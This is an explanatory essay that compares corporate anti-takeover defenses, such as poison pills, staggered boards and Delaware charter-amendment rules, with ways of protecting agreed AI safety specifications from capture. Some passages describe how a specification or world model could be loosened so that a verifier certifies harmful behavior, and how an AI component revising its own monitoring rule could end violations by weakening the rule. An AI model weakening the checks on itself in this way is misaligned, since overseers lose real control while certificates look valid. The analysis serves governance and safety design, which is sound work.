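# Corporate anti-takeover defenses as models for protecting AI safety rules from capture

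## How control of a company or a specification lets someone rewrite its rules

Corporate takeover defenses are legal devices that make it more expensive for an outsider to gain control of a company against its board's wishes. Karpoff and Wittry (2022), in *Corporate Takeover Defenses*, include provisions in a company's founding documents, certain board actions, and state laws that shield local companies from unwanted bids. They report that in the United States, over 99% of mature listed companies and 92% of newly listed ones have at least one of the six defenses in a widely used index.

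Company lawyers built anti-takeover defenses for a problem that other groups can also face. When a group writes down rules and leaves a lawful way to change them, someone may try to take control of that process. Some AI safety researchers want to write precise specifications of what an AI system may and may not bring about, and have software check the system's behavior against them. If several developers or governments agreed on such a specification, they would need a procedure for changing it, and somebody might try to take that procedure over. Companies have about four decades of experience with modern defenses and well over a century of fights for control. How much of that experience applies to AI specifications is an open question, and the answer depends on how control of a company turns into power over its rules.

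### Who can change a company's rules

Delaware is the most common legal home of American public companies, according to the *Public Company Handbook* by the law firm Perkins Coie. A Delaware company has two layers of rules. The charter, formally the certificate of incorporation, is the founding document that the company files with the state. It covers matters such as the company's purposes and the rights of each class of shares. The bylaws cover how the company conducts its affairs and may not contradict the charter. Shareholders elect a board of directors, which manages the company or supervises the people who do.

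Bylaws are fairly easy to change. Under the Delaware Code, shareholders can amend them by vote, and the charter may give the directors the same power without taking it from the shareholders. The charter itself is harder to change. The Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law* lays down these steps:

1. The board adopts a resolution that sets out the amendment and declares it advisable.
2. The board puts the amendment to a special meeting or the next annual meeting of shareholders.
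3. Holders of a majority of the outstanding shares entitled to vote approve it. If the amendment would damage the rights of one class of shares, a majority of that class has to approve it too.
4. The company files a certificate with Delaware's Secretary of State. The amendment takes effect on filing, or on a later date that the certificate names, at most 90 days away.

Because the third step requires a majority of outstanding shares, an amendment at a company with 100 million voting shares needs more than 50 million votes, however many are cast. If holders of only 70 million shares vote, over 71% of those shares must be voted in favor, so not voting has the same effect as voting no. There are exceptions for minor matters (a change of name normally needs no shareholder vote), but the company's purpose is not among them. Unless the charter demands more, the board and holders of a bare majority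 of the shares can rewrite that purpose.

The board and the shareholders can therefore each veto a charter amendment. Open Casebook's *DGCL Sec. 242*, a teaching text, likens the charter to a constitution: shareholders cannot start an amendment, and the board cannot complete one alone. The double veto is weaker than it looks because the shareholders choose the board. Under the Delaware Code, holders of a majority of the shares can ordinarily remove any director, with or without cause. So a buyer of just over half the votes can replace the directors, have the new ones propose an amendment, and approve it with the buyer's own shares. The default removal rule is different for a staggered board, where only some of the directors stand for election each year.

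### Tender offers and proxy contests

A hostile bidder can try to take control of a company by buying its shares or by replacing its board. In a tender offer, the bidder bypasses the directors and offers to buy shares from the shareholders, usually for more than the market price. In the 1960s some bidders kept these offers open only briefly, so shareholders hurried to sell for fear of missing the premium. Congress responded with the Williams Act of 1968. According to Karpoff and Wittry, the resulting rules require investors to disclose stakes of 5% or more and bidders to keep an offer open for at least 20 days.

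In a proxy contest, the bidder nominates its own candidates for the board and asks the other shareholders for proxies, which let it cast their votes for those candidates. This costs far less than buying the company but gives the bidder less control. If its candidates win a majority of the seats, they can change the bylaws, provided the charter lets directors do so. They can also propose charter amendments, but the bidder still needs other shareholders' votes to pass them.

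Paramount used both routes against Warner Bros. Discovery, the owner of HBO and CNN. In early December 2025, Warner agreed to sell its studios and streaming business to Netflix. Three days after the announcement, Paramount opened a tender offer for Warner's shares, according to Bloomberg's *Paramount Extends Tender Offer for Warner Bros. Shares* (2026). It offered $30 a share in cash. Paramount (2026) added the second route on January 12, 2026, announcing that it would nominate directors at Warner's annual meeting. Screen Daily reported that it also planned to propose a bylaw requiring a shareholder vote before Warner could split off its Global Networks division, an example of how a bidder can try to change a target's rules before gaining control.

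By January 21 Paramount had received only about 7% of Warner's shares, according to TheWrap's *Paramount Launches Proxy Fight, Extends Warner Bros. Discovery Tender Offer Deadline*. Paramount then raised its price to $31, Netflix withdrew, and Paramount and Warner signed a merger agreement in late February. The takeover closed on October 6, according to Grantham-Philips (2026), *Paramount completes its takeover of Warner Bros to become one Hollywood giant*. The hostile bid had become an agreed deal at a higher price, which is also a common hope for takeover defenses. Perkins Coie advises boards that standard defenses will not stop a well-financed bid that serves the shareholders, but will generally give them time to weigh the offer, look for alternatives and bargain.

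Incumbent managers can also abuse their power to set a company's rules, and some of the earliest takeover defenses were abuses of this kind. When railroad-era raiders such as Jay Gould began buying up blocks of shares in the 1860s, managers responded by moving shareholder meetings, changing bylaws without notice and issuing new shares to friendly investors.

### A safety specification as a charter

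The nearest thing to a charter in AI safety comes from *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), which proposes building AI systems around three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines mathematically which effects are acceptable. A verifier checks the system, or each of its outputs, and produces evidence that it meets the specification according to the world model. The evidence may be a full proof or an upper limit on the probability of a violation.

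One of their examples is a machine that makes DNA to order. The world model relates molecular structures to disease. The specification requires the machine to refuse sequences that someone could use to produce a pathogen and to accept useful ones. Before synthesizing each order, the system has to establish that the risk stays below a conservative limit. Ordinary testing may miss some failures, while a proof would cover every case that the model covers.

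However, the guarantee depends on the quality of the model and the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the world model has at most an ε chance of being wrong at each step, and a proof covers n steps, the system should meet the specification in the real world with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a thousand, that minimum is about 90% for 100 steps and only about 37% for 1,000.

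A specification can fail because "harm" has no sharp boundary, or because a measurable proxy for harm may stop tracking it once a capable system optimizes against the proxy. Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications on a scale from 0 (no specification) to 7 (one that captures everything people might want in every context). Any specification below 7 leaves something out, and the parties to a real agreement would probably start well below that level.

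They would therefore need an amendment channel, meaning the people, votes, delays and technical steps through which they can lawfully change the rule. The same channel would attract anyone who wanted to remove or weaken the rule. A verifier tests behavior against whatever specification is in force, so an attacker who can loosen the specification does not need to fool the verifier or tamper with the AI. The certificates would remain valid but guarantee less. The world model needs the same protection, because if it omits some harm, the verifier can approve behavior that causes that harm even though the specification is unchanged.

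Control of a specification matters more when rivals have agreed on it. Dalrymple and colleagues hope that certificates that anyone can check would let parties cooperate with little mutual trust, much as verification has helped nuclear treaties. They say that collective deliberation should ideally set the acceptable level of risk. They describe no procedure in their main text for changing a specification after the parties have agreed on it.

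*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists guaranteed safety by design among its research areas. The largest practical changes have come at ARIA, a British government research agency that funds a program on the idea. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that the agency had dropped plans to fund specialized AI for this purpose because general models were improving faster than expected, and had turned to tools for mathematical proof and auditing. In *Safeguarded AI*, the program's thesis as of May 2026, Ammann judges that timely international consensus on letting powerful AI act only through verified checks has become less likely. A specification agreed between governments is thus still a proposal, and may be further off than it was in 2024.

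Ammann also makes the amendment problem seem more pressing wherever people do use such tools. As AI makes proofs easier to produce, she writes, the need for trust "concentrates into the specs" and the assumptions around them. The program is interested in how people can update specifications as they learn, how affected groups can deliberate over acceptable risks, and how institutions can stay accountable. Two critical papers suggest that early specifications would need many corrections. *The Missing Layer* (2026) argues that translating human intent into machine-checkable form is not yet a mature engineering discipline. *Epistemic Traps* (2026) argues that verification against a given model is too weak a standard, because an agent with a flawed picture of the world can settle into unsafe behavior that is rational given its beliefs.

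### The analogy and the two errors

The parts of a company and of a safety agreement line up roughly as follows.

| Company | AI safety agreement | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Charter | Safety specification, with its world model | Judges interpret a charter; software applies a specification as written |
| Shareholders | Parties to the agreement, such as developers or governments | Shareholders can sell their votes along with their shares; governments have no such market |
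| Board of directors | Body that proposes or adopts amendments | The law already defines a board's powers; the parties would have to create their own body |
| Hostile bidder | Party that seeks control of the amendment channel for its own ends | A bidder usually pays for control; a capturing party might use political pressure or a software flaw |

Little published work directly draws the analogy between corporate takeover defenses and protections for AI safety rules. Evidence about companies is relevant to AI specifications only where the same mechanism operates in both, so each defense needs its own argument.

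In both cases, the process for changing rules can fail in two ways. Someone can gain control of it and rewrite a rule for their own ends, or it can keep the parties from fixing a rule that is mistaken or out of date. If every change is harder to make, the first failure becomes rarer but the second more common.

In companies, the second error is often that nobody can remove bad managers. Karpoff and Wittry cite theory and evidence that the threat of a takeover is enough to discipline managers, and institutional investors often object that defenses protect managers and deprive shareholders of good offers. A useful defense would have to hinder looters more than it hinders reformers. This is hard, partly because the two can look alike at the time of the vote and both will claim to be reformers.

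*Protected Cores Are Not Enough* (Lanotte, 2026) deals with both errors in software. It describes a monitor that applies rules of the form "when A happens, B must follow within a set time, with at least a set probability". In a hospital, A might be a low-oxygen alarm and B a documented response by staff. When staffing or equipment changes, the old rule may no longer fit, so an AI component suggests revisions. If it could also activate them, it might end all violations by weakening the rule, so Lanotte allows it only to propose. A separate program, the governor, rejects any revision that alters a core fixed by the designers, gathers new evidence on the candidate it selects, and activates that candidate only if the evidence is good enough.

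Protecting the core's wording is not enough. If critical alarms make up 5% of all alarms, a revised rule could show 95% success overall while staff missed every critical one. Lanotte's remedy is to test the critical cases separately, which takes longer because the monitor has to watch about 20 alarms to see one critical one. If the designers put too much into the core, no revision is possible. The governor also tries only one candidate for each version of the rule, so if that candidate never passes, the old version stays in force.

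Lanotte's experiments use synthetic data, and the failures occur without an attacker because the proposer favors high overall success. He also takes the core as given in his guarantees. Institutions have to settle who may change the core and by what vote, and companies have a record on that question.

### How researchers measure the effect of a defense

Economists mostly study that record by measuring how a defense affects a company's value, using three main methods. The first compares companies by Tobin's Q, a company's market value divided by the replacement cost of its assets (in practice, their book value). A company with a market value of $12 billion and assets of $10 billion has a Q of 1.2. If companies with a defense have lower Qs than similar companies without it, the defense may be doing harm, or weak companies may be more likely to adopt it. The second method, the event study, avoids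 some of that ambiguity by looking at the few days around an announcement. The researcher takes the share's actual return and subtracts the return predicted from the whole market's movement. But investors may have expected the news, or may take a new defense as a sign that a bid is near. The third method, the natural experiment, uses a change that companies did not choose, such as a court ruling or a new state law, and compares how affected and unaffected companies fare over the same period.

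Even natural experiments may not cleanly isolate a defense's effect. Karpoff and Wittry point out that some companies lobbied for the state laws that protect them, and that most states let companies opt out. They interpret the research as showing that defenses raise the value of some companies and lower the value of others, and that the effect can change over a company's life. Used this way, all three methods also have a limitation for AI rules, because they measure what a defense is worth to shareholders, and a company can gain value while abandoning the purpose in its charter.

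## Poison pills: penalizing anyone who accumulates too much control

The poison pill is the first defense American boards turn to when a hostile bidder appears. It is hard to study with the methods just described because almost any board can adopt one overnight. Once one shareholder's stake reaches a set threshold, usually 10% to 15% of the shares, the pill (formally, a stockholder rights plan) lets every other shareholder buy new shares at a steep discount. The shareholder who reached the threshold is excluded, and so ends up with a much smaller part of the company and a financial loss.

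### From rights to dilution

Anderson (2026), in *The Evolution of the Poison Pill*, compared the texts of 3,500 pills. The modern version works like this:

1. The board gives shareholders one right for each share they own. It needs no shareholder vote to do so.
2. At first nobody has a reason to use the rights. Each one lets its owner buy a hundredth of a preferred share, at an exercise price of typically three to five times what a common share costs.
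3. A holder's stake reaches the trigger, and that holder's own rights become void.
4. After about ten days, every other right "flips in": its owner can now buy common shares worth twice the exercise price.
5. The other holders buy, the company issues the new shares, and the triggering holder's fraction of the company shrinks.

Suppose a company has 100 shares that trade at $50, making it worth $5,000. Its pill has a 15% trigger and an exercise price of $100. A bidder acquires 15 shares, worth $750. For each of the other 85 shares, the holder can now buy $200 worth of stock for $100, or four new shares at $25 each. If every holder buys, the company issues 340 shares and takes in $8,500. It then has 440 shares and is worth $13,500, or about $30.68 a share. The bidder's 15 shares are now 3.4% of the company and worth about $460.

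The other shareholders gain the $290 that the bidder loses. Their old and new shares together are worth about $13,040, or $4,540 after subtracting the $8,500 they paid, compared with $4,250 before. A shareholder who declines the offer suffers the same dilution as the bidder, so nearly everyone has a reason to take part.

However, the shareholders in this example have to find $8,500 in cash for a company that was worth $5,000. Pills therefore gained an exchange feature, which first appears in Anderson's data in December 1987. The feature lets the board swap each valid right for one new share, with no payment.

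| | Before the trigger | After discounted purchases | After a one-for-one exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares outstanding | 100 | 440 | 185 |
| Value of the company | $5,000 | $13,500 | $5,000 |
| Value per share | $50 | $30.68 | $27.03 |
| Bidder's stake | 15% | 3.4% | 8.1% |
| Value of bidder's shares | $750 | about $460 | about $405 |

With these numbers, the bidder in an exchange loses less voting power but more money. If the bidder keeps buying, the board can adopt another pill and dilute it again.

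### The board's power to switch it off

Until someone reaches the trigger, the board can cancel the pill by redeeming the rights for a nominal sum. Without this power, a pill would block friendly mergers as well as hostile bids. Gordon's *The Rejected Threat of Corporate Vote Suppression* explains the logic through Delaware merger law, which requires the board to agree to a merger before shareholders vote on it. The pill gives the board the same first say over a tender offer, because the bidder must either persuade the directors to redeem the rights or win a proxy contest to install directors who will.

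A pill makes it expensive to buy influence but still allows people to win it by argument. Gordon's example is the investment firm Engine No. 1, which ran a climate campaign at ExxonMobil in 2021. It owned only 0.02% of the company, but shareholders elected three of its candidates to the board. This is promising for anyone who wants to stop looters without stopping reformers, although the result depends on where the trigger is set and what counts toward it.

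The first rights plan showed what can happen when a board loses the power to redeem. The paper company Crown Zellerbach adopted it in July 1984 on the advice of Martin Lipton, the lawyer usually credited with inventing the pill. It had no flip-in, only a "flip-over", which let shareholders buy the acquirer's stock at half price if the acquirer later merged with the company. In May 1985 the financier James Goldsmith deliberately crossed the trigger and then did not merge. He suffered no dilution, but the rights were now irredeemable, which made it harder for the company to bring in a friendlier buyer. Goldsmith gained control at about $1 less than his tender offer price. The law firm Skadden closed this loophole that December with the first pill that flipped in as soon as a holder passed an ownership threshold, and by the end of 1988 all new pills had this feature.

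Lawyers still disagree about whether the board should be able to redeem a pill for a short time after someone triggers it. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Redemption Mechanisms in Poison Pills* (2023), 70 of 130 pills from 2020 to early 2023 were "trip wires", which end the board's power to redeem as soon as the pill is triggered. A grace period gives the board time to correct a mistake. It also gives a bidder a reason to trigger the pill and see whether the directors back down, which is why Lipton's firm generally advised against it.

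Investors very rarely trigger a pill deliberately. One of the few cases came at Selectica, which had past losses it could set against future taxes. Under federal tax rules, purchases by holders of 5% or more could destroy that benefit. When Versata began buying its shares, Selectica lowered its pill's trigger, and Versata crossed it anyway. The board used the pill's exchange feature, and Nasdaq halted trading in the shares for a month while the company and its agent worked out how to carry out the exchange. Although lawyers had been refining pills for more than twenty years, they had to fix this feature afterward by letting boards place the new shares in a trust until they know who should receive them. A voting rule in software could have similar faults that nobody discovers until it is triggered, but its designers could test the trigger beforehand.

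### What the Delaware courts allow

The legal test comes from *Unocal v. Mesa Petroleum*, which the Delaware Supreme Court decided in 1985. Directors who adopt a defense have to show that they had reasonable grounds to see a threat to the company and that their response was reasonable in relation to it. Later that year, the court applied this reasoning to the pill in *Moran v. Household Intern., Inc.* Household, a financial and transport company, had adopted a flip-over pill by a board vote of 14 to 2 before any bidder had appeared. Buying 20% of the shares or making a tender offer for 30% would trigger it. John Moran, a director who also chaired Household's largest shareholder, sued and lost.

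Goldsmith's success may have helped the pill survive. Anderson argues that the court upheld it partly because it did not look very powerful, and that lawyers then built much stronger versions on the same precedent. He describes the ruling as a policy decision. Delaware's legislature had not acted on takeovers, he says, and the court in effect let private law firms write takeover law and revise it as they went. Britain's Takeover Code, by contrast, forbids managers from using a pill against a live bid without shareholders' consent.

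*Moran* also kept directors under enhanced scrutiny when they decide whether to redeem a pill in response to a bid, as Wolfe, Shannon and Ashman point out in *Practical Lessons to Be Learned Concerning Poison Pills*. But it left the limits of the directors' duty largely undefined, and lawyers argued about them for 25 years, up to the Airgas contest.

Delaware's courts have been much firmer about pills that bind future boards. Under a "dead hand" pill, only the directors who adopted it, or successors they approve of, can redeem it. Under a "slow hand" pill, a new board has to wait before redeeming it. Either version can defeat a bidder who wins a proxy contest. In 1998 the Court of Chancery, Delaware's specialist business court, rejected a dead hand pill in *Carmody v. Toll Brothers*, and the state Supreme Court struck down a slow hand pill in *Quickturn v. Shapiro* because it took away part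 of a board's basic responsibility to negotiate a sale of the company. Some scholars disagree and value dead hand pills as a form of commitment. Drafters of an AI specification may likewise want to bind successors they do not trust. In Delaware, though, shareholders who elect new directors are entitled to directors with full powers.

The other major limit came from Williams, a natural gas pipeline company that adopted a pill in March 2020, after its share price had fallen by about 55% since January. No bidder or activist was pursuing it. One director, a retired takeover lawyer, wanted a one-year moratorium on shareholder activism of any kind. McCormick (2021), in *The Williams Companies Stockholder Litigation*, the Chancery ruling on the case, found these features unusually severe:

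- The trigger was 5%. Only 2% of the pills that the board's own bankers had identified had a trigger below 10%.
- Investors counted as one group if they knowingly acted "in parallel" toward a common goal of influencing control, and some further fact, such as attending meetings or exchanging information, suggested that they meant to.
- Under a "daisy chain" clause, two investors who had never met could count as a group because each was acting with the same third investor.
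- Officers and directors were exempt when acting in those roles.
- The exemption for passive investors was narrower than the directors had intended, because the text made a list of conditions cumulative, apparently by mistake.

Most of the directors admitted they had not read the pill's key features before the lawsuit. McCormick held that a general worry about activism could not justify a pill, because directors are not allowed to protect shareholders from the risk of voting unwisely. She assumed for the sake of argument that the board could guard against investors who secretly build up a large stake, but found the pill out of proportion to that threat and blocked it. The state Supreme Court affirmed her decision in November 2021.

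Gordon's analysis of the case shows how the low trigger and the broad definition of a group made each other worse. An activist limited to owning less than 5% needs more allies, but the more shareholders it talks to, the more likely some of them will count as part of its group and face dilution. The board's power to redeem the pill doesn't solve this problem, because an activist would have to ask the directors for permission to campaign against them, whereas a bidder can reasonably ask a board to approve a merger.

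Williams was an extreme case of a longer trend. Anderson reports that triggers of 20% to 30% were standard in 1987 and that 15% later became the norm. Triggers in pills that protect tax losses fell as low as 4.9%. Boards also began to use pills against activists as well as bidders. The wording of pills changed less than these changes suggest. It evolved quickly until about 1990 and has been fairly stable since 2000, and a 1989 pill already included the idea of parallel action. In 1987, Lipton's firm produced a version that let a bidder call a shareholder vote on its offer, but rival lawyers mocked it, and almost no examples exist after 1989. Boards and their advisers chose which features to keep, so it is not surprising that a feature giving shareholders a decision disappeared.

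### The shadow pill and the evidence

According to figures Williams's bankers gave its board, the number of active pills at public companies fell from 946 at the end of 2009 to 55 at the end of 2019. But many companies, including Williams, had a draft pill "on the shelf" that they could adopt quickly. The legal scholar John Coates pointed out in 2000 that every company effectively has a "shadow pill", since its board can adopt a real one at short notice without asking shareholders. Bidders therefore have to plan for a pill even when the target doesn't have one.

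Researchers who compare companies with and without pills are thus comparing one protected group with another. Many of them nonetheless found that companies with pills had lower values. Martijn Cremers and Allen Ferrell put the difference at 5% of Tobin's Q, and at up to 16% in some versions of their analysis. *The Insignificance of Clear-Day Poison Pills* (Catan, 2016) tested whether pills were the cause, using data on over 2,100 companies from 1996 to 2014. It examined "clear-day" pills, which boards adopt with no specific threat in view. It found the same negative association, but the timing did not suggest that pills caused it. Value fell sharply two to three quarters before adoption, did not fall significantly in the quarter of adoption, and was stable afterward. Companies were adopting pills after their business had run into trouble.

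Catan also studied companies that dropped their pills. In December 2004 Institutional Shareholder Services, which advises large investors on how to vote, told its clients to withhold votes from directors who adopted or renewed a clear-day pill. Over 90% of companies kept their pill until its scheduled expiry, and more than 70% of those then let it lapse. Boards had set the expiry dates when they adopted the pills, so the timing probably had little to do with how the company was doing. Catan found no association between dropping a pill and a company's value, though values should have risen if pills had been holding them down. This is good evidence that having a visible pill makes little difference to a company's value, but it doesn't show what would happen if boards lost the power to adopt one.

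State laws offer a way to approach that question, because some states passed laws strengthening boards' right to use pills, and they did so at different times. Cremers, Litov and colleagues (2023), in *Poison Pills in the Shadow of the Law*, found that these laws raised the value of companies, especially innovative ones whose assets are mostly intangible. They also found that after a law passed, likely takeover targets adopted more pills and unlikely targets adopted fewer. They think pills help mainly by committing a company to a stable, long-term course, and less by giving it extra bargaining power against bidders, though they accept that pills may sometimes entrench managers. Their result deserves some caution, because Baker (2023), in *State Antitakeover Provisions Don't Actually Do Much*, applied newer statistical methods to the research on state takeover laws and found little evidence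 that such laws had any consistent effect.

Ofer Eldar and Michael Wittry studied about fifty pills that companies adopted early in the pandemic, between March and May 2020, most of which were to expire after a year. According to Gordon's summary, companies whose share price had fallen furthest and where an investor had meaningfully increased its stake gained 12.7% on the day they adopted a pill, and 24% over a ten-day window. Companies without such an investor saw no gain. Eldar and Wittry infer that pills can create value by letting managers concentrate on a crisis. Gordon notes that the sample is small and that investors may instead have taken the pill as a sign that a bid at a higher price was coming, which would also explain the gains.

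For a safety specification, the commitment result is the most interesting of these findings, but one of the less secure. Developers may be more willing to spend money on complying with a rule if they expect it to last. Delaware boards can wait for a threat before adopting a pill because statutes and precedents already give them the power to respond. But an agreement between developers or governments would have no such "shadow pill" unless its founders created one. They would have to write a cap in from the start or give somebody emergency power to impose one, and others might then try to capture that power.

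### A voting cap for a specification

The natural counterpart of a pill is a rule that reduces a party's voting power over amendments once that party, or a coalition acting as one, holds too large a share of the votes. The arithmetic can be the same as in a corporate pill. If a party reaches 15 votes out of 100 and everyone else's votes then count five times, the others have 425 votes and the party's share drops to 3.4%. A gentler rule would ignore only the votes above the cap. This would keep a party that crossed the cap by accident from losing nearly all its influence, but it would also remove the penalty for trying to exceed it.

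A cap like this would deter less than a pill does. The bidder in the earlier example lost $290 of its own money, whereas a government that gathered votes through political pressure would lose only the votes. The deterrent would be closer to a pill's in organizations that vote with tradable tokens, because those votes cost money. With equal votes, a 15% cap also makes sense only if there are at least seven members, and only a handful of developers are at the frontier of AI. If a group of ten lost four members, each of the remaining six would hold 16.7% and be over the cap, so the rule would have to count only votes that a party gains by its own actions, such as a merger or a deal with another member.

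Hidden coalitions are a harder problem. Five parties with 14% each would all be under a 15% cap, but together they would have 70% of the votes, enough to pass an amendment that needs two thirds. To prevent this, the rule has to define when separate parties are acting as one, and the Williams pill shows how easily such a definition can go too far. Under that pill, exchanging information and attending meetings counted as evidence that investors were acting together. AI developers might do the same things because several of them had found the same flaw in the specification and were working together to correct it. A definition broad enough to catch every secret alliance would also penalize the cooperation that a safety agreement needs, and a false trigger could take votes away from the people who best understood the flaw.

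Penalizing concealment is one way to reduce both problems. McCormick discusses a proposal by Guhan Subramanian, a Harvard professor, for a pill with a 5% trigger that spares any holder who discloses the stake within two days. A related proposal would let a bidder that discloses promptly acquire up to 15% or 20%. McCormick did not decide whether such pills would be lawful. A safety agreement could let parties coordinate openly up to a fairly high cap, but take away an undeclared alliance's votes at a much lower one. Enforcing this would still require detecting undeclared alliances, which is difficult when governments can make promises to each other in private.

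Somebody also has to be able to switch the cap off, to correct a false trigger or allow a change that almost everyone wants. If the body that adopts amendments has this power, anyone who captures that body can remove the cap. If nobody has it, the parties could end up like Crown Zellerbach, with a defense they can no longer withdraw. Companies manage this risk by giving the power to directors whom shareholders can replace. A safety agreement could give it to a separate body, but the parties would need a way to replace that body's members that the capped party did not control.

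That party might also try to change the rules about the switch. Potter Anderson's *A Note of Caution* describes such a case at Hollinger International, a newspaper company controlled by Conrad Black. The board adopted a pill aimed at Black despite bylaw amendments that stood in its way, and Black then announced a deal that would have passed control to the Barclay family. The court upheld the pill and struck down the amendments because they had been made in bad faith, even though they complied with Delaware's corporation statute. Software that checked only whether a change followed the correct procedure would have accepted those amendments. The clauses that set the cap and determine who can waive it therefore need at least as much protection as the specification.

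## Staggered boards: making a change of control take years

A hostile bidder facing a poison pill can try to replace the directors who control it. A staggered board, also called a classified board, slows this down because shareholders usually elect only a third of the directors each year, for three-year terms. *The Powerful Antitakeover Force of Staggered Boards* (Bebchuk, Coates and Subramanian, 2002) dates the earliest example among some 2,500 large American companies to 1920. Companies have usually defended staggered boards as a way to keep experienced directors. Since the pill appeared, staggered boards have become the strongest takeover defense in common use, apart from shares with extra votes.

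### Two elections to win five seats

Suppose a company has nine directors and its shareholders meet every May. Shareholders can remove a director early only for cause, such as fraud. A bidder appears in June 2027, and every outside shareholder supports it.

| Date | Event | Bidder's directors | Incumbents |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2027 | The bidder announces its offer, a month after the annual meeting | 0 | 9 |
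| May 2028 | The bidder wins the three seats up for election | 3 | 6 |
| May 2029 | The bidder wins the next three seats | 6 | 3 |

The bidder needs five seats for a majority, so it waits 23 months. If it had appeared in April 2028, it would still have waited 13 months. Bebchuk and colleagues compare this delay, in years, with the delay under other election rules:

| How shareholders can replace the board | Shortest wait | Longest wait | Average wait |
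|---|---|---|---|
| All at once, at any time | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All at once, at the annual meeting | 0 | 1 | ½ |
| One third at each annual meeting | 1 | 2 | 1½ |
| All at once, every third year | 0 | 3 | 1½ |

The last rule is hypothetical, because American states generally require an election every year. The average wait would be the same as with a staggered board, but the rule would protect incumbents less, because a bidder could make its offer just before an election. With a staggered board, a bidder must wait at least a year no matter when it makes its offer, and many buyers cannot leave a large purchase undecided for that long.

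Having to win two elections is a separate obstacle. Shareholders are reluctant to give a third of the board to a bidder that has not named a price, so the bidder has to make a firm offer before the first election and keep it open until the second. Suppose the company is worth $100 a share today and will be worth either $130 or $70 in a year, with equal chances, and that it is always worth 20% more to the bidder. Shareholders will refuse a firm offer of $110 if the company does well and accept it if the company does badly, in which case the bidder will pay $110 for something worth $84 to it. An offer above $130 would win in both cases, but the company will be worth only $120 to the bidder on average. With a single election a year from now, the bidder could wait to see how the company did and then make an offer that suited both sides.

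### Why it needs a pill, and what makes it effective

A staggered board does little to stop a takeover by itself. A bidder could buy most of the shares in a tender offer, and the directors would usually resign rather than spend a year resisting an owner who was certain to replace them. A poison pill prevents this by making a large stake prohibitively expensive to acquire.

The pill is also weak by itself if shareholders can replace the whole board quickly. In June 1995, IBM offered $60 a share for the software company Lotus and asked Lotus's shareholders for written consents to replace all six directors. Less than a week later, Lotus agreed to sell for $64 a share. When a company has both a pill and a staggered board, a bidder can't buy control or quickly replace the board with its own people.

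Bebchuk and colleagues call a staggered board "effective" if a bidder cannot dismantle it without first winning control of the board. This takes three conditions:

- The charter establishes it, not the bylaws, which shareholders can change alone.
- Shareholders can remove directors only for cause, which is Delaware's default rule for staggered boards.
- Shareholders cannot enlarge the board and fill the new seats. Otherwise a bidder facing nine incumbents could create ten more seats and win control in one vote.

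Of the 56 takeover targets with staggered boards in their sample, 11 failed this test. A supermajority rule can close a gap. At Circon, whose staggered board passed the test, shareholders could not have enlarged the board without first changing the bylaws, which required the votes of two thirds of all shares. Employees and directors held about 25%, so the bidder would have needed 89% of the rest.

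Most large companies adopted their staggered boards before anyone could have known how strong they would be in combination with a poison pill, whose legal force the courts settled between 1985 and about 1990. Shareholders who had voted for continuity on the board found they had given the directors something close to a veto over takeovers, which they could not repeal without those directors' consent. Proposals to abolish staggered boards won an average of 16.4% of the vote in 1987 and 52.7% in 2000, but the votes were not binding and boards routinely ignored them. An AI safety agreement could go wrong in the same way, because two safeguards that each look moderate may be almost impossible to overcome together, so drafters would have to test their rules in combination.

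### Air Products and Airgas

The best-known test of a poison pill combined with a staggered board was Air Products' attempt to buy Airgas, a rival industrial gas company. Air Products first approached Airgas privately in October 2009, and Airgas turned it down. In February 2010 Air Products made Airgas shareholders a tender offer of $60 a share in cash, which it later raised several times. Airgas had both defenses, and its board had nine seats.

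The law firm Gibson Dunn (2010) reported that Air Products won all three seats up for election at the annual meeting on September 15, 2010. Air Products also proposed a bylaw to move future annual meetings from August to January. Holders of 45.8% of the shares entitled to vote supported it, which was a majority of the votes cast. Under the bylaw, the next election would have been four months later, in January 2011, and could have given Air Products a majority of the board.

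The bylaw's legality depended on one phrase in Airgas's charter, under which directors' terms expired at the annual meeting "held in the third year following the year of their election". For directors elected in 2008, the third year was 2011, so a January 2011 meeting qualified. The Court of Chancery upheld the bylaw on October 8. Potter Anderson's *Airgas, Inc. v. Air Products and Chemicals, Inc* explains that the Delaware Supreme Court reversed the decision on November 23 because it read the charter as giving directors terms of roughly three years. The court called cutting a term short by eight months a "de facto removal", according to Bayard (2010). Changing the staggered terms required 67% of the vote, which Air Products did not have.

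In December Air Products made its final offer of $70 a share. The Airgas board refused because it thought the company was worth at least $78 a share. According to Quimbee's case summary, *Air Products and Chemicals, Inc. v. Airgas, Inc*, the trial that followed showed that most of the shareholders were willing to sell, whether or not the price was adequate. It also showed that the three directors Air Products had put on the board had come to support the pill.

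Chancellor William Chandler ruled on February 15, 2011, that Airgas's board could keep its pill. He found that the board had acted in good faith and had relied on three outside financial advisers (Hamilton 2011), but he said he was not endorsing a right to "just say never". Richards, Layton & Finger's *Air Products & Chemicals, Inc. v. Airgas, Inc* (2011) reports that he said the state Supreme Court's precedents constrained his decision. Bebchuk and colleagues had proposed in 2002 that courts should make a board give up its pill after losing one election fought over an offer, and Airgas's board had already lost such an election.

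Air Products could still have tried to remove the whole board with 67% of the vote, or waited another eight months for the next class of directors to come up for election. It withdrew instead. In May 2016 the French company Air Liquide bought Airgas for $143 a share.

By that measure the directors were right to refuse $70. The price had doubled in a little over five years, while the S&P 500 index had risen by a little over half (both before dividends). However, the sale price also reflects events that nobody could have foreseen in 2011, and shareholders who wanted to sell at $70 were forced to take the risk of waiting. Air Products' own nominees had every reason to favor the bid but changed their minds after seeing the company's internal information, which is better evidence of good judgment.

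Even so, the defenses would have protected the board just as well if it had been wrong. In August 1996 U.S. Surgical offered $18 a share for Circon, almost 70% above the market price. One of Circon's directors advised the chief executive to wait because "something will happen". U.S. Surgical won two board seats more than a year after its offer, but then another company bought U.S. Surgical and dropped the bid. In September 1998 Circon sold itself for 17% less than the original offer.

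### What happens after a hostile bid

To see which outcome is more typical, Bebchuk and colleagues collected 92 hostile bids for American companies from 1996 to 2000 and compared the 45 targets that had effective staggered boards with the 47 that did not.

| Outcome | Effective staggered board | No effective staggered board |
|---|---|---|
| Independent after 9 months | 60% | 34% |
| Sold to the first bidder within 9 months | 16% | 32% |
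| Sold to another buyer within 9 months | 24% | 34% |
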